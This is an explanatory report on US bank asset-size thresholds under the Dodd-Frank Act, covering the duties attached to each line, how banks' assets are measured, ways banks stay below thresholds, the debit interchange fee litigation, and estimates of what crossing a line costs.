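# Bank asset-size thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act and how banks stayed below them

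## The $10 billion and $50 billion lines and the duties attached to them

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, to tighten the regulation of banks and other financial firms. Many of its costlier duties apply only to banks above a certain size. Some duties began at $10 billion in assets, and heavier ones began at $50 billion. Bankers knew about these thresholds in advance, and many slowed their bank's growth or delayed a merger to stay below them. Their behaviour is useful evidence for anyone who has to set a threshold in a rule or judge whether firms are avoiding one.

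A bank's assets are what it owns, mostly the loans it has made but also bonds, other securities and the money it keeps at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Customers' deposits are debts, since the bank has to pay them back. Most large American banks belong to a bank holding company, a parent that may also own a securities dealer or an insurer. The usual measure of size, total consolidated assets, covers the assets of the whole group.

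In *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, Labonte and Perkins (2021) put the median bank at about $300 million in assets and the largest at over $3 trillion. Of the 5,050 banks they counted at the end of 2020, about 150 held more than $10 billion.

When a small bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees deposits, typically moves its customers to a healthy bank, and the damage stays mostly local. A large bank's failure can spread to other firms. Those that lent to it or traded with it take losses, perhaps large enough to make them fail too. If the bank runs short of cash, it has to sell assets quickly, and a big enough sale lowers the price for everyone else who holds the same assets. The danger that such trouble disrupts the whole financial system is called systemic risk.

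In 2008 the government rescued firms such as Bear Stearns and AIG because it feared the effects of their collapse. But as Labonte and Perkins explained in an earlier briefing, *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017), creditors who expect a rescue have less reason to watch what a bank does with their money, so the bank may be able to borrow cheaply and take more risk than it otherwise would.

### What began at $10 billion

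Two of the four main duties at $10 billion concern a bank's own soundness. Both come from section 165 of the Act, which Congress amended in 2018. The earlier wording is in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* (2017). A publicly traded bank holding company had to set up a risk committee of its board, with at least one expert in managing the risks of large, complex firms. A financial company also had to run its own annual stress test, calculating whether its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything) would survive a severe recession, and publish a summary of the result.

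The two $10 billion thresholds were worded inconsistently. The committee rule covered companies with "not less than" $10 billion in assets and the stress-test rule covered those with "more than" $10 billion, so a listed holding company with exactly $10 billion would have needed a committee but not a stress test.

Banks with more than $10 billion in assets also became subject to examination by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the Act created, for compliance with consumer-protection law. For smaller banks, the ordinary regulator does this examination. Many of the CFPB's rules apply to smaller banks too, so the threshold affects who examines a bank more than which rules it must follow.

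The remaining duty is a limit on debit card fees. Each time a customer pays by debit card, the merchant's bank pays an interchange fee to the bank that issued the card, and merchants bear the cost. Section 1075 of the Act, known as the Durbin Amendment, required the Fed to cap that fee for issuers with $10 billion or more in assets. KFGO reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) that Congress acted after learning that banks had made billions from the fees.

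The cap on debit card interchange fees is a price rule unrelated to systemic risk. Without it, the merchant and its bank would pay at least as much on a purchase made with a card from a $9 billion bank as on one made with a card from an $11 billion bank. Bank size matters only because the rule exempts small issuers.

Avoiding the fee cap undermines the law more than avoiding a stress test does. A bank that stays small to escape a stress test is still less dangerous, at least by the law's own measure, so part of the law's purpose survives. But when a bank stays small to keep its uncapped fees, merchants go on paying the fees that Congress meant to cut, which defeats the purpose of the cap.

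On 26 October 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for a truck stop named Corner Post and ordered the Fed to rewrite its 2011 rule capping debit-card fees. According to KFGO, the judges found that the Fed had let the fees cover expenses that Congress meant to exclude. The order does not take effect until the Fed has had a chance to appeal. Merchants had long argued that the cap was too high, as Law360 noted in *8th Circ. Says Fed Must Rewrite Debit Swipe-Fee Cap*. A lower cap would leave the $10 billion line in place but make it more expensive to cross.

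### What began at $50 billion

At $50 billion the target was systemic risk. In section 165 Congress told the Fed to set "enhanced prudential standards" for bank holding companies of that size, meaning safety rules stricter than those for smaller banks and stricter again as the danger grew. In practice a company that reached the line had these main duties:

- It had to undergo a yearly stress test run by the Fed, and run its own test twice a year instead of once.
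- It had to send the Fed an annual capital plan showing that it would still meet its capital requirements under stress, and if the Fed rejected the plan it could pay no dividends until the Fed approved a new one.
- It had to test every month whether it could meet its cash needs in a crisis, and keep a buffer of assets that it could quickly sell.
- It had to write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in good order without special help from the government.
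- It had to keep its exposure to any single outside company within 25% of its own capital, once the Fed had written the detailed rule (which was still only a proposal in late 2017).
- It had to employ a chief risk officer.

Some living wills ran to tens of thousands of pages, Labonte and Perkins reported, and regulators found all eleven plans in the first wave inadequate. Other powers went unused. If the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main regulators, declared a company a "grave threat" to financial stability, the company would have to keep its debt to no more than 15 times its equity. By the end of 2017, the council had never declared a bank to be such a threat.

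In 2017 the Fed's stress-test rules covered 27 American holding companies and the US arms of 12 foreign banks. Coverage depended on legal form as well as size. Six holding companies with more than $50 billion were exempt from most of the standards because they owned savings institutions ("thrifts") rather than banks, and one bank was exempt because it had no holding company. Congress also barred large holding companies that had taken government money in the crisis from leaving the regime by selling their banks, a provision that lawyers nicknamed "Hotel California".

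### Where the numbers came from

The record contains more than one explanation for the $50 billion threshold. The Senate committee that drafted the bill wrote that it wanted a graduated approach that would avoid identifying any particular company as systemically significant. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended the figure on similar grounds in 2011. He argued that the threshold was well below the size of any bank that people thought too big to fail, so the companies above it did not form an unofficial list of banks that the government would save. If only the largest banks had faced the stricter rules, lenders might have assumed that the government was promising to rescue them.

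The Clearing House, an association owned by large banks, gave a less flattering account in 2014, which Labonte and Perkins describe in a footnote. It said that an early Senate bill would have left the Fed supervising only holding companies above $50 billion, and that Congress dropped this plan during drafting but the figure remained in the bill. The account deserves some caution because the association's owners stood to gain from a higher threshold. It doesn't contradict the other accounts, though, since the figure could have survived by accident and been defended on reasonable grounds later.

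No one in these accounts derived $50 billion from a measurement of how dangerous banks of that size are. Tarullo suggested $100 billion in 2014, and Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, later suggested $125 billion, indexed to rise over time. Labonte and Perkins looked for a better threshold in the data but found no natural break except among the very largest banks, below which each bank is only a little smaller than the one before.

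The reason for the $10 billion line has to be inferred. Members of Congress often justify size exemptions as relief for community banks, the small local lenders that take deposits and make ordinary loans. The Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, both define community banks as those with up to $10 billion in assets. Congress may have chosen a size already commonly considered small, but it is just as possible that the agencies took their figure from the Act.

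### One number or a finer test

The case for a threshold based only on assets is mostly practical. Everyone knows where the line is, and banks and regulators can tell which side a bank is on without complicated analysis. Labonte and Perkins add that a test with several conditions gives a bank several things to rearrange to qualify.

A fixed asset threshold is also hard to challenge in court. For financial companies that are not banks, Congress instead had the oversight council decide case by case which ones were systemically important. The council designated four, but by the end of 2017 a judge had thrown out MetLife's designation and the council had withdrawn two others, leaving one.

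However, size is a rough proxy for what regulators care about, which is a bank's importance to the financial system. International regulators score the largest banks on 12 indicators, which cover size, ties to other financial firms, complexity, activity abroad and how easily others could take over the bank's work. A score above 130 marks a bank as important to the global system. At the end of 2015, Capital One, with $334 billion in assets, scored 20. State Street, roughly $100 billion smaller, scored 148 because it looks after securities and handles payments for much of the financial industry. Zions Bancorporation scored 3, although its $60 billion in assets put it well inside the enhanced regime. These scores measure global importance and could miss a bank that matters only within the United States, but that probably doesn't fully explain gaps this wide.

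Asset size is also a poor proxy for risk among small banks. In *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City analysis, Marsh (2025) points out that small banks may be more likely to fail than large ones because they tend to lend in one region or one line of business. Many failed in the 1980s when oil prices collapsed and the economy of the American Southwest declined as a result.

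Marsh still cautiously favors asset lines. Finer definitions need new data, take staff time and lead to disputes between banks and supervisors, and they may not sort banks much better. As a check, Marsh compared the $10 billion rule with the FDIC's research definition of a community bank, which also considers location and type of business. In the 1980s the two counts of community banks differed by about 2,000. The gap is now 204, and a few specialty banks account for most of it.

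That is decent evidence that the $10 billion line separates community banks from other banks about as well as a more elaborate test would. It has no bearing on whether the $50 billion line identified banks whose failure would endanger others, but the scores of Capital One and Zions suggest that the line did this poorly.

The other objection is that the line can discourage banks from growing. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would serve its customers best, and earn the most, at $10.1 billion. The extra $200 million of lending would bring on every duty attached to the line at once, so the bank may decide not to grow. Economists use the term "notch" for a point where total cost jumps as a quantity passes a line. An income-tax bracket doesn't create a notch, because the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's edge and nobody loses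 by earning one more dollar. The jump is hardest on banks that have only just crossed the line, since the cost of writing a living will or running a stress test is largely fixed and they have the least income to spread it over.

A notch gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Bunching is the resulting excess of firms just below a line, compared with the number expected if the line did not exist. In a rough count by Labonte and Perkins, 160 banks were within 5% below one of the asset lines in US bank regulation at the end of 2020, and 128 were within 5% above one. These counts are weak evidence about the effects of Dodd-Frank. More than half of the 160 banks were under a $500 million line unrelated to the Act, and only nine were just under $10 billion. Small banks also outnumber large ones at every scale, so some excess below each line would appear even without a rule.

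Congress knew about the problem, and in section 165 it told the Fed to avoid, as far as possible, "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the enhanced standards when a company's risk changed only slightly. It also let the Fed raise the $50 billion threshold for some of these standards, including living wills, if the oversight council recommended it. The Fed could not raise the threshold for its stress tests or the capital and liquidity rules. The instruction to avoid sharp changes did not apply to the duties at $10 billion.

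### The lines in 2010 and now

Congress changed most of the systemic-risk thresholds in 2018 but left the consumer and card-fee thresholds alone. The U.S. Code now sets the general threshold for enhanced standards at $250 billion, though the Fed may apply individual standards to banks with $100 billion or more if it can give reasons. The Code also counts any bank that regulators have identified as globally important as having $250 billion in assets, whatever its actual size.

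The right-hand column below follows Labonte and Perkins's 2021 account of the rules the Fed wrote under the 2018 law. Where it shows $250 billion, the duty also applies to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets if the bank exceeds $75 billion on certain measures of risk, such as short-term borrowing from financial markets. These thresholds may soon change again. In October, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin.

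| Duty | Line in the 2010 Act | Line now |
|---|---|---|
| Capped debit interchange fees | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Supervision by the CFPB | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Risk committee of the board | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Stress tests run by the company | $10 billion | $250 billion |
| Chief risk officer (under the Fed's risk-management rules) | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Stress tests run by the Fed | $50 billion | $100 billion |
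| Annual capital plan | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Liquidity stress tests | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Resolution plan | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Limit on exposure to one company | $50 billion | $250 billion |

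## How a bank's assets are counted and when the duties begin

A $10 billion threshold needs rules for whose assets count and on what date they are measured. The Dodd-Frank Act left much of this to the regulators, who chose different methods for different duties. As a result, a bank can be above $10 billion for one purpose and below it for another.

### The fee cap: one day a year

For the cap on debit card fees, only a bank's assets on 31 December matter. Under Regulation II, the Fed's rule for carrying out the Durbin Amendment, a card issuer is exempt for a calendar year if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of the previous year. Affiliates' assets count wherever in the world they are, even if the affiliate isn't a bank. Trust assets that the group manages for clients don't count. BankersOnline's *Sec. 235.5* reprints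 this part of the rule with the Fed's official commentary.

An issuer that ends the year with $10 billion or more in assets has until the following 1 July to comply. If its assets are below $10 billion on the next 31 December, it is exempt again from 1 January, so it loses about six months of uncapped fees. The Federal Reserve publishes lists of exempt and non-exempt issuers on its *Interchange Fee Standards* page to help card networks tell which issuers qualify for the exemption.

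### Consumer supervision: four quarters in a row

The Act didn't specify how to measure a bank's size for supervision by the CFPB. In 2011, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the CFPB and the NCUA, which supervises credit unions, set out a method in a joint statement, *Determination of Depository Institution and Credit Union Asset Size*. They use the total assets in the Call Report, a financial return that every bank files each quarter. A bank comes under CFPB supervision after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion and leaves it after four at or below that amount. Either change takes effect in the following quarter.

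For the first count, the agencies made an exception and used each bank's size on 30 June 2011, close to when the CFPB received its powers. A bank above $10 billion that day came under the CFPB whatever its earlier size, and could not leave before July 2012.

The agencies used a four-quarter rule because they wanted stability. If they checked size at frequent single dates, a bank near the threshold would not know who its supervisor would be, and a small change in assets could suddenly bring in a new one. They adapted the rule from one the FDIC already used in charging for deposit insurance. Nothing in their statement suggests that they were thinking about avoidance. The Federal Reserve OIG (2024), the inspector general's office that also audits the CFPB, described the same four-quarter test as in use.

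A Call Report covers one bank, not the whole group. Suppose a holding company owns two banks with $6 billion each in assets. The fee cap applies to both because Regulation II adds their assets together. The CFPB supervises neither, because each bank's Call Report shows less than $10 billion. If the banks merge, the agencies combine their past reports. If their combined assets exceeded $10 billion in each of the four quarters before the merger, the CFPB would generally begin supervising the merged bank in the first full quarter afterward, without waiting another year.

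### Enhanced standards: a four-quarter average

For the heavier duties, regulators average a group's total consolidated assets over its four most recent quarterly reports. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 252.31 Applicability* (2019), a bank holding company whose average reaches $100 billion must meet the liquidity and risk-management standards by the first day of the fifth quarter afterwards. If the average reached $100 billion at the end of March 2027, the duties would begin on 1 April 2028.

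Leaving these duties behind is harder than becoming subject to them, because the company must be below $100 billion in each of four consecutive quarters. A single quarter at or above that threshold restarts the count. The 2019 tailoring rule, which sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories with increasing duties, follows the same pattern. Under eCFR's *§ 252.5 Categorization of banking organizations*, a bank moves up based on its average but moves down only after four straight quarters below the relevant thresholds. A bank that changes category has less time to adapt, with a deadline at the start of the second quarter after the change.

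The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019) explains that the regulators wanted a measure that would reflect significant changes in a bank's risks but not temporary fluctuations. Some commenters asked for at least 18 months to comply with a stricter category, and some wanted the regulators to be able to overlook a temporary increase. The regulators kept their timetable and refused to make case-by-case adjustments, because they thought such adjustments would make the rules less predictable and weaken banks' incentive to manage their risks over the long term.

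The original $10 billion duties under section 165 also came with long delays. *Federal Regulators Publish Final Stress Testing Requirements* (2012), a summary by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, describes a company-run test for organisations whose assets averaged more than $10 billion over four quarters. In the OCC's version, which LegalFix reprints, a bank began testing in the second calendar year after the year it crossed the threshold. Listed holding companies that reached $10 billion had until the ninth quarter afterwards, or about two years, to meet the risk-committee rule, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2014).

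| Duty | Whose assets count | How a bank enters | When the duty begins | How a bank leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit fee cap | The issuer and all its affiliates | $10 billion or more on 31 December | By the next 1 July | Below $10 billion on a later 31 December |
| CFPB supervision | The individual bank | More than $10 billion in four consecutive quarters | The next quarter | $10 billion or less in four consecutive quarters |
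| Company-run stress test (OCC version, old $10 billion line) | The individual bank | Four-quarter average above $10 billion | The second calendar year after the year of crossing | Below the line in four consecutive quarters |
| Liquidity and risk-management standards | The holding company and its subsidiaries | Four-quarter average of $100 billion or more | The fifth quarter after crossing | Below $100 billion in four consecutive quarters |

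### One bank under each test

Suppose a listed holding company owns one bank and nothing else. It reports $9.8 billion in assets at the end of March, $10.1 billion in June, $10.2 billion in September and $9.9 billion in December.

Under the year-end test, only the $9.9 billion counts, so the bank keeps its uncapped fees for all of the next year. It also stays out of CFPB supervision, because it was above $10 billion in only two quarters and the test requires four. But if the CFPB had already been supervising the bank, it would have remained under supervision with the same figures, because leaving requires four consecutive quarters at or below $10 billion.

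The four figures add up to $40 billion, so the average is exactly $10 billion. Under the old section 165 thresholds, that average would have required a risk committee but not a stress test.

If the last two figures were swapped, the bank would report $9.9 billion in September and $10.2 billion in December. The average would be the same and the CFPB still would not supervise the bank, but the fee cap would apply from 1 July. The bank would lose at least six months of uncapped fees because its assets were $300 million higher on one day.

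### How large a dip each test requires

The tests also differ in how much a bank has to do to avoid them. A bank that would otherwise hold a steady $10.2 billion has to shed a little over $200 million by 31 December to escape the fee cap, and it can grow back in January. Under a test that uses a four-quarter average, a dip in one quarter lowers the average by only a quarter of its size, so the bank would have to shed about $800 million at one quarter-end or about $200 million at all four.

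The CFPB's test is easier to avoid than one based on average assets. It requires four consecutive quarterly reports above $10 billion, so a bank that dipped to $10 billion or less every December could stay out of CFPB supervision indefinitely. If it had no sizeable affiliates, a dip to just under $10 billion would also keep it exempt from the fee cap. Requiring four quarters in a row protects a bank from changing supervisors by accident, but does little to stop one that is trying to avoid the change. The requirement works much better as a condition for leaving CFPB supervision, because the bank then has to stay at or below the threshold for a year.

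An average of quarter-end totals has a weakness too, because a bank can lower it by shrinking briefly at the end of each quarter. The FDIC's definition for stress tests, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 325.2*, averages the totals in the four latest Call Reports, which show balances on four days of the year. Commenters on the 2019 rule warned that banks could make such temporary adjustments. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC answered that they would monitor what banks reported, in particular by comparing banks' short-term borrowing from financial markets at quarter-end with its level during the quarter. That may discourage the practice, but an average of daily balances would deal with it directly.

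Counting affiliates' assets prevents a $15 billion bank from dividing itself into two $7.5 billion banks under the same parent and collecting uncapped fees at both. The CFPB's count leaves out affiliates, so a bank could split this way to avoid CFPB examination. The risk is probably small, though, because setting up a second bank and dividing the customers is a lot of work just to change examiners.

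### Lowering the count without shrinking the business

A bank near a threshold can reduce its reported assets while keeping most of its customers and income. The simplest way is to sell loans or securities and use the cash to repay debts. The sale alone doesn't lower total assets, because the cash is also an asset.

In a securitisation, the bank sells a pool of loans to a separate entity, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. If the accounting rules treat this as a genuine sale, the loans leave the bank's balance sheet. The bank often still collects the loan payments for a fee, and the borrowers may notice no difference.

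A bank can also reduce its assets by placing customers' deposits at other banks through a deposit network. The deposits and the cash behind them then appear on the other banks' balance sheets. The customers still deal with the original bank, which may be able to bring the money back after the reporting date.

All of this undermines the fee cap more than the safety rules. A bank that sells loans outright passes the risk of default to the buyer, but it keeps its cardholders and the uncapped fees from their card use.

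The best-documented case here involves the much higher threshold of $700 billion, at which a bank enters Category II of the tailoring rule and faces stricter capital and liquidity requirements. US Bancorp came close to that size in late 2022 when it bought MUFG Union Bank, which helped lift its assets from $601 billion to $675 billion in one quarter. According to American Banker's *U.S. Bancorp sheds assets to avoid stricter regs* (2023), the bank then sold about $30 billion of securities and disposed of some mortgages. Its assets fell from $682 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $668 billion in the third.

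In October 2023 the Fed dropped a requirement that U.S. Bancorp meet the Category II rules by the end of 2024. U.S. Bancorp's *2023 Annual Report* describes this as relief from a commitment the bank had made in connection with the purchase, so the bank had been facing those rules early, while its assets were still under $700 billion. The bank's chief executive, Andy Cecere, told analysts that it was not under an asset cap, but the company said it would monitor total assets closely to stay in Category III.

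Banking Dive later reported the view of Vivek Juneja, an analyst at JPMorgan, that US Bancorp had been securitising and selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion. Juneja was judging the bank's motive from outside, and a bank may sell assets for other reasons, such as improving its capital position. The company's own comments in 2023 make Juneja's view plausible, at least for that year's sales.

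The tailoring rule makes this kind of management somewhat harder because it uses other measures besides total assets. One of its $75 billion risk measures is off-balance-sheet exposure, which includes commitments to lend that a bank has not yet had to honour. A bank that moves business off its balance sheet may therefore reach the $75 billion threshold. The $10 billion tests have no such additional measure.

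### Cards issued through a partner bank

A bank's asset total includes the assets of affiliates under common control with it, but not those of an independent company it contracts with. A technology firm that wants to offer debit cards can therefore make an agreement with a bank that has less than $10 billion in assets. The bank issues the cards and holds the customers' accounts, while the firm runs the app and finds the customers. Because the bank is the issuer under Regulation II, the firm's assets don't count, however large it is, and the two can share the uncapped fees.

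Regulation II prohibits circumvention and evasion. But it exempts small issuers from that prohibition as well as from the cap, so the arrangement is within the rules as written.

Critics call it a loophole because merchants pay uncapped fees on cards from a business that may have millions of customers, while an ordinary bank with $11 billion in assets can collect only capped fees on its own cards. Total assets are also a poor guide to the size of a card business, because fees depend on how much customers spend. Customers who spend their pay soon after it arrives generate plenty of fees but leave little on deposit, so a small bank can run a very large card programme and stay well below $10 billion in assets.

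Defenders reply that the small bank earns income it could not get from its own customers alone, and that Congress meant to protect small issuers. The fees can also pay for accounts with no monthly charge or minimum balance, which help people who find ordinary bank accounts expensive. And the bank plays a real role, since it holds the money and answers to its regulators for how the programme is run.

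These benefits are real, but merchants pay for them, and a $50 billion bank that offered free accounts could make much the same argument for uncapped fees. The law allows the arrangement, but the critics seem to have the better case about the cap's purpose.

Regulation II exempts certain reloadable prepaid cards from its cap on debit interchange fees whatever the issuer's size, but the cards lose the exemption if the cardholder may have to pay an overdraft fee or a fee for the month's first withdrawal from the issuer's own ATM network. The small-issuer exemption has no comparable condition. The Fed or Congress could require partner programmes to offer low-cost accounts in return for uncapped fees, or could count the technology firm's assets along with the bank's.

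## What crossing each line costs a bank

A bank that crosses a threshold gives up some income and takes on new expenses. At $10 billion, the largest cost for a bank with many retail customers is probably the debit card fees it can no longer collect. This cost is also the easiest to calculate, because the Fed publishes the formula.

### The debit fee cap

Regulation II limits the interchange fee on each purchase to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. A bank that meets the Fed's fraud-prevention standards may add one cent:

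maximum fee = $0.21 + (0.0005 × purchase price) + $0.01

The maximum is 24 cents on a $40 purchase. Most of that is fixed, so the maximum rises only to 32 cents on a $200 purchase and falls only to about 22 cents on a $5 one.

The Fed put the average fee in 2009, before the cap, at about 44 cents. After the cap took effect in October 2011, the average at covered banks fell to about 24 cents. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also described the capped fee as about half the earlier average.

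Suppose a bank with just over $10 billion in assets has 200,000 active cardholders, who each make 300 purchases a year at an average of $40, or 60 million purchases in total. If its fee falls from 44 cents to 24 cents per purchase, the bank loses $12 million a year. It loses about half that in the calendar year after it crosses the line, because the cap doesn't apply until 1 July. The 44-cent figure is an old average, so a bank estimating its own loss would need to use its current fee.

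The loss depends on the number of card purchases and hardly at all on assets. A bank of the same size that lends mainly to businesses might handle 10 million debit purchases a year and lose $2 million. The two banks therefore have very different reasons to stay below $10 billion, although the same rules apply to both.

Liberty Street Economics cited an estimate by Fed economists that banks above the line together lose about $10 billion a year in income, even after allowing for increases in other fees. That total is a poor guide to the cost for a bank near the line, because a few very large banks issue so many of the debit cards. The largest issuers are JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, according to *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026).

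### What happened to account fees and shop prices

A bank can try to recover the lost income from its customers. The retail bank in the example would need to charge each cardholder another $60 a year, or $5 a month, to make up all of it. Some customers would probably leave for a smaller bank that still collects uncapped fees, so a bank that has just crossed the line may have trouble charging that much.

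The evidence suggests that banks recovered part of the money this way. In *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (2022), Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Natasha Sarin compared branch-level account terms at capped and exempt banks, and found that free checking accounts became much rarer at the capped banks. They also studied petrol station prices and found that merchants passed on only a limited part of their savings to customers.

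*Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki 2026), written for the International Center for Law and Economics, similarly concluded that the cap led banks to raise fees and offer less free checking, with little evidence of meaningful savings for shoppers. Zywicki is an advocate in this dispute, and the paper calls for Congress to repeal or reform the existing thresholds and not to extend the debit cap to credit cards. The center has taken money from many companies, including some whose interests align with the positions it publishes and some whose interests conflict with them.

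Merchants counter that the Fed set the cap too high for the law to deliver what Congress intended. Retail Litigation Center's *Corner Post, Inc. v. Federal Reserve* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that the Fed counted costs the law excludes, and that retailers have paid billions of dollars in inflated fees as a result. In his own brief, Senator Richard Durbin (2026), after whom the amendment is named, argued that the law has improved the debit card system but that the extra costs the Fed allowed have reduced the benefit.

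The evidence on account fees is stronger than the evidence on shop prices, partly because a bank's monthly charge is easy to observe. A merchant that saves 20 cents on a $40 purchase saves 0.5% of the price. If a third of its sales are on debit cards from capped banks, passing on the whole saving would lower its prices by about 0.17% on average. Prices move for many other reasons, so a study could miss a change that small even if shoppers did receive the savings. Some merchants also had little to pass on. The maximum fee on a $5 purchase is more than 4% of the price, and a merchant whose fee was mainly a percentage of the price may have paid less than that before the cap.

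The cap probably moved some of the cost of debit cards from merchants to bank customers, and it remains uncertain how much of the savings merchants passed on to shoppers. A bank that crosses the line can reduce its net loss by raising account fees, but only as far as its customers will tolerate.

### Where the cap stands in late 2026

The 21-cent formula still applies, but a bank planning to cross $10 billion can't count on it lasting. The legal dispute is about which costs the fee may cover. The Durbin Amendment requires the Fed to consider the incremental cost of authorising, clearing and settling a particular purchase, and to distinguish it from costs that are not specific to that purchase. In its 2011 rule, the Fed also let banks recover some fixed processing costs, fraud losses, transaction monitoring costs and fees paid to card networks.

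Retailers challenged the rule in Washington and lost on appeal in 2014. According to ABA Banking Journal's *North Dakota federal court vacates Regulation II* (2025), the court deferred to the Fed's interpretation under the Chevron doctrine. The Supreme Court has since abolished that doctrine, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. In a separate 2024 decision, it allowed the truck stop Corner Post to sue over the 2011 rule, because the business opened in 2018 and could not have been harmed earlier.

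In August 2025 Judge Daniel Traynor, in North Dakota, ruled for Corner Post. He held that only incremental costs count and that a single cap for every bank and every purchase doesn't fit the law. But he suspended the ruling during the appeal so that fees would not become unregulated.

Three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously upheld Traynor's decision this October. The Fed had argued that matching the fee to each transaction would be too complicated. Two days after the judges ruled, KFGO reported that the Fed had not said whether it would go to the Supreme Court.

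A federal court in Kentucky reached the opposite result in September 2025, in a case brought by the restaurant Linney's Pizza. The restaurant appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which scheduled a hearing for October 2026 and had not ruled by early November. If the Sixth Circuit rules for the Fed, two appeals courts will have disagreed about the same rule since the end of Chevron, which would make a Supreme Court case more likely.

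Separately, the Fed proposed in 2023 to lower the base amount from 21 cents to 14.4 cents, using newer data on what large issuers spend. PYMNTS described the proposal as still pending after the Kentucky ruling. It had not taken effect by November, when the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *Monthly Deposits* (2026), still listed the base as 21 cents.

For the retail bank in the example, a base of 14.4 cents would raise the cost of crossing by about $4 million a year, to roughly $16 million. The courts could push the fee down further. If a rewritten rule allowed only 10 cents per purchase, the bank would lose about $20 million a year. But if the old rule lapsed before the Fed replaced it, the cost would be zero until the new rule arrived.

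Banks argue that the court's reading would lead to new caps below most issuers' transaction costs, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit receives amicus brief from banking trade associations on Regulation II* (2026). Whether that is true depends on which costs one includes, which is the question in the lawsuits.

### Staff, systems and examinations

The other costs of crossing are harder to estimate because they are spread across a bank's ordinary budget. At $10 billion, a bank gets a new examiner, the CFPB, which enforces 19 consumer-protection regulations. The CFPB's examination manual was 924 pages long when Liberty Street Economics described it in 2016. The bank spends more on staff to prepare records, answer the examiners and correct the problems they find.

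Under the original rules, a bank also had to pay for its own stress test. This meant building models to forecast its income and loan losses in several economic scenarios, collecting the data and checking the work each year. Congress removed this requirement for banks at the $10 billion threshold in 2018, so a current estimate should exclude its cost.

The duties that began at $50 billion require larger teams, and one of them, holding a buffer of easily sold assets, also reduces a bank's income because the bank could earn more by lending the money. If the rule makes a $50 billion bank keep an extra $2 billion in government bonds, and loans would have earned two percentage points more after losses, the bank gives up $40 million a year. That could easily exceed the salaries of everyone who works on the rule. Only the extra holdings count as a cost of the rule, though, because a careful bank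 would hold some of these assets anyway.

The table separates the costs by when a bank is likely to bear them.

| Item | Before the line | One-off | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit fee cap | Forecasting the loss | Changing account fees and terms | Lost interchange income |
| CFPB examination | Practice reviews, early hiring | Filling gaps in records | Staff to deal with examiners |
| Company-run stress test | Collecting data on past losses | Building the models | Running, checking and publishing the test |
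| Liquidity rules | Trial reports on cash needs | New reporting systems | Monthly tests, lower income from the buffer |
| Resolution plan | Mapping subsidiaries and contracts | Writing the first plan | Updating it |

A rough budget for a bank just over $10 billion in assets under the original rules might include 15 more staff. At $80,000 each, the rate implied by a conversion in Zywicki, they would cost $1.2 million a year. The budget might also include a one-time $3 million for systems and consultants, and $500,000 a year for maintaining the systems. The staffing and system figures are assumptions that a bank would replace with its own.

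| Cost | Retail bank, 60 million debit purchases | Business lender, 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lost interchange income, per year | $12.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Extra staff, per year | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Maintaining systems, per year | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total per year | $13.7 million | $3.7 million |
| One-off spending | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

Lost fees make up almost 90% of the retail bank's yearly cost. They would still exceed its compliance budget if that budget tripled. For the business lender, lost fees and compliance costs are about equal.

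The yearly total of $13.7 million is about $10.8 million after tax at a 21% rate. If the bank earns a profit of 1% on its assets, it needs about $1.1 billion of additional assets to replace that money. It would therefore earn less at $10.5 billion than it did just under $10 billion, and would catch up at around $11.1 billion. The business lender needs only about $300 million of additional assets to catch up.

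### Spending before the line

Some of this spending begins years before a bank reaches the threshold. Supervisors expect a bank approaching it to be ready when the new duties begin, and some of the work can't be done quickly. A stress-test model needs several years of data on how the bank's own loans performed. If the bank didn't keep those data in a usable form, it has to reconstruct them.

Huntington Bancshares, a regional bank based in Ohio, began preparing for the $250 billion line before reaching it. Preparing early is sensible for a bank that expects to cross, because it then doesn't have to hire specialists and replace computer systems all at once.

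Once a bank has paid for new systems, it can't get the money back by staying small, so only the remaining costs discourage it from crossing the line. The full cost matters earlier, when the bank decides whether to start preparing. A bank with $8 billion in assets might therefore choose to grow more slowly, well before it gets close to $10 billion.

The formal grace periods described earlier only partly help with this. A bank that has a year or two after crossing can postpone some hiring, but it needs to have already collected any data required for earlier years.

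### How far to trust a cost figure

Banks have a reason to give high figures for the cost of regulation, since high figures may persuade Congress to raise a threshold or the Fed to soften a rule. They can reach those figures without inventing any costs. A growing bank needs better risk management whatever the law requires, but it can attribute the full cost to the threshold. It can also report the fees it lost without subtracting the account charges it raised to replace them. In a voluntary survey, the banks with the biggest complaints may be the most likely to answer.

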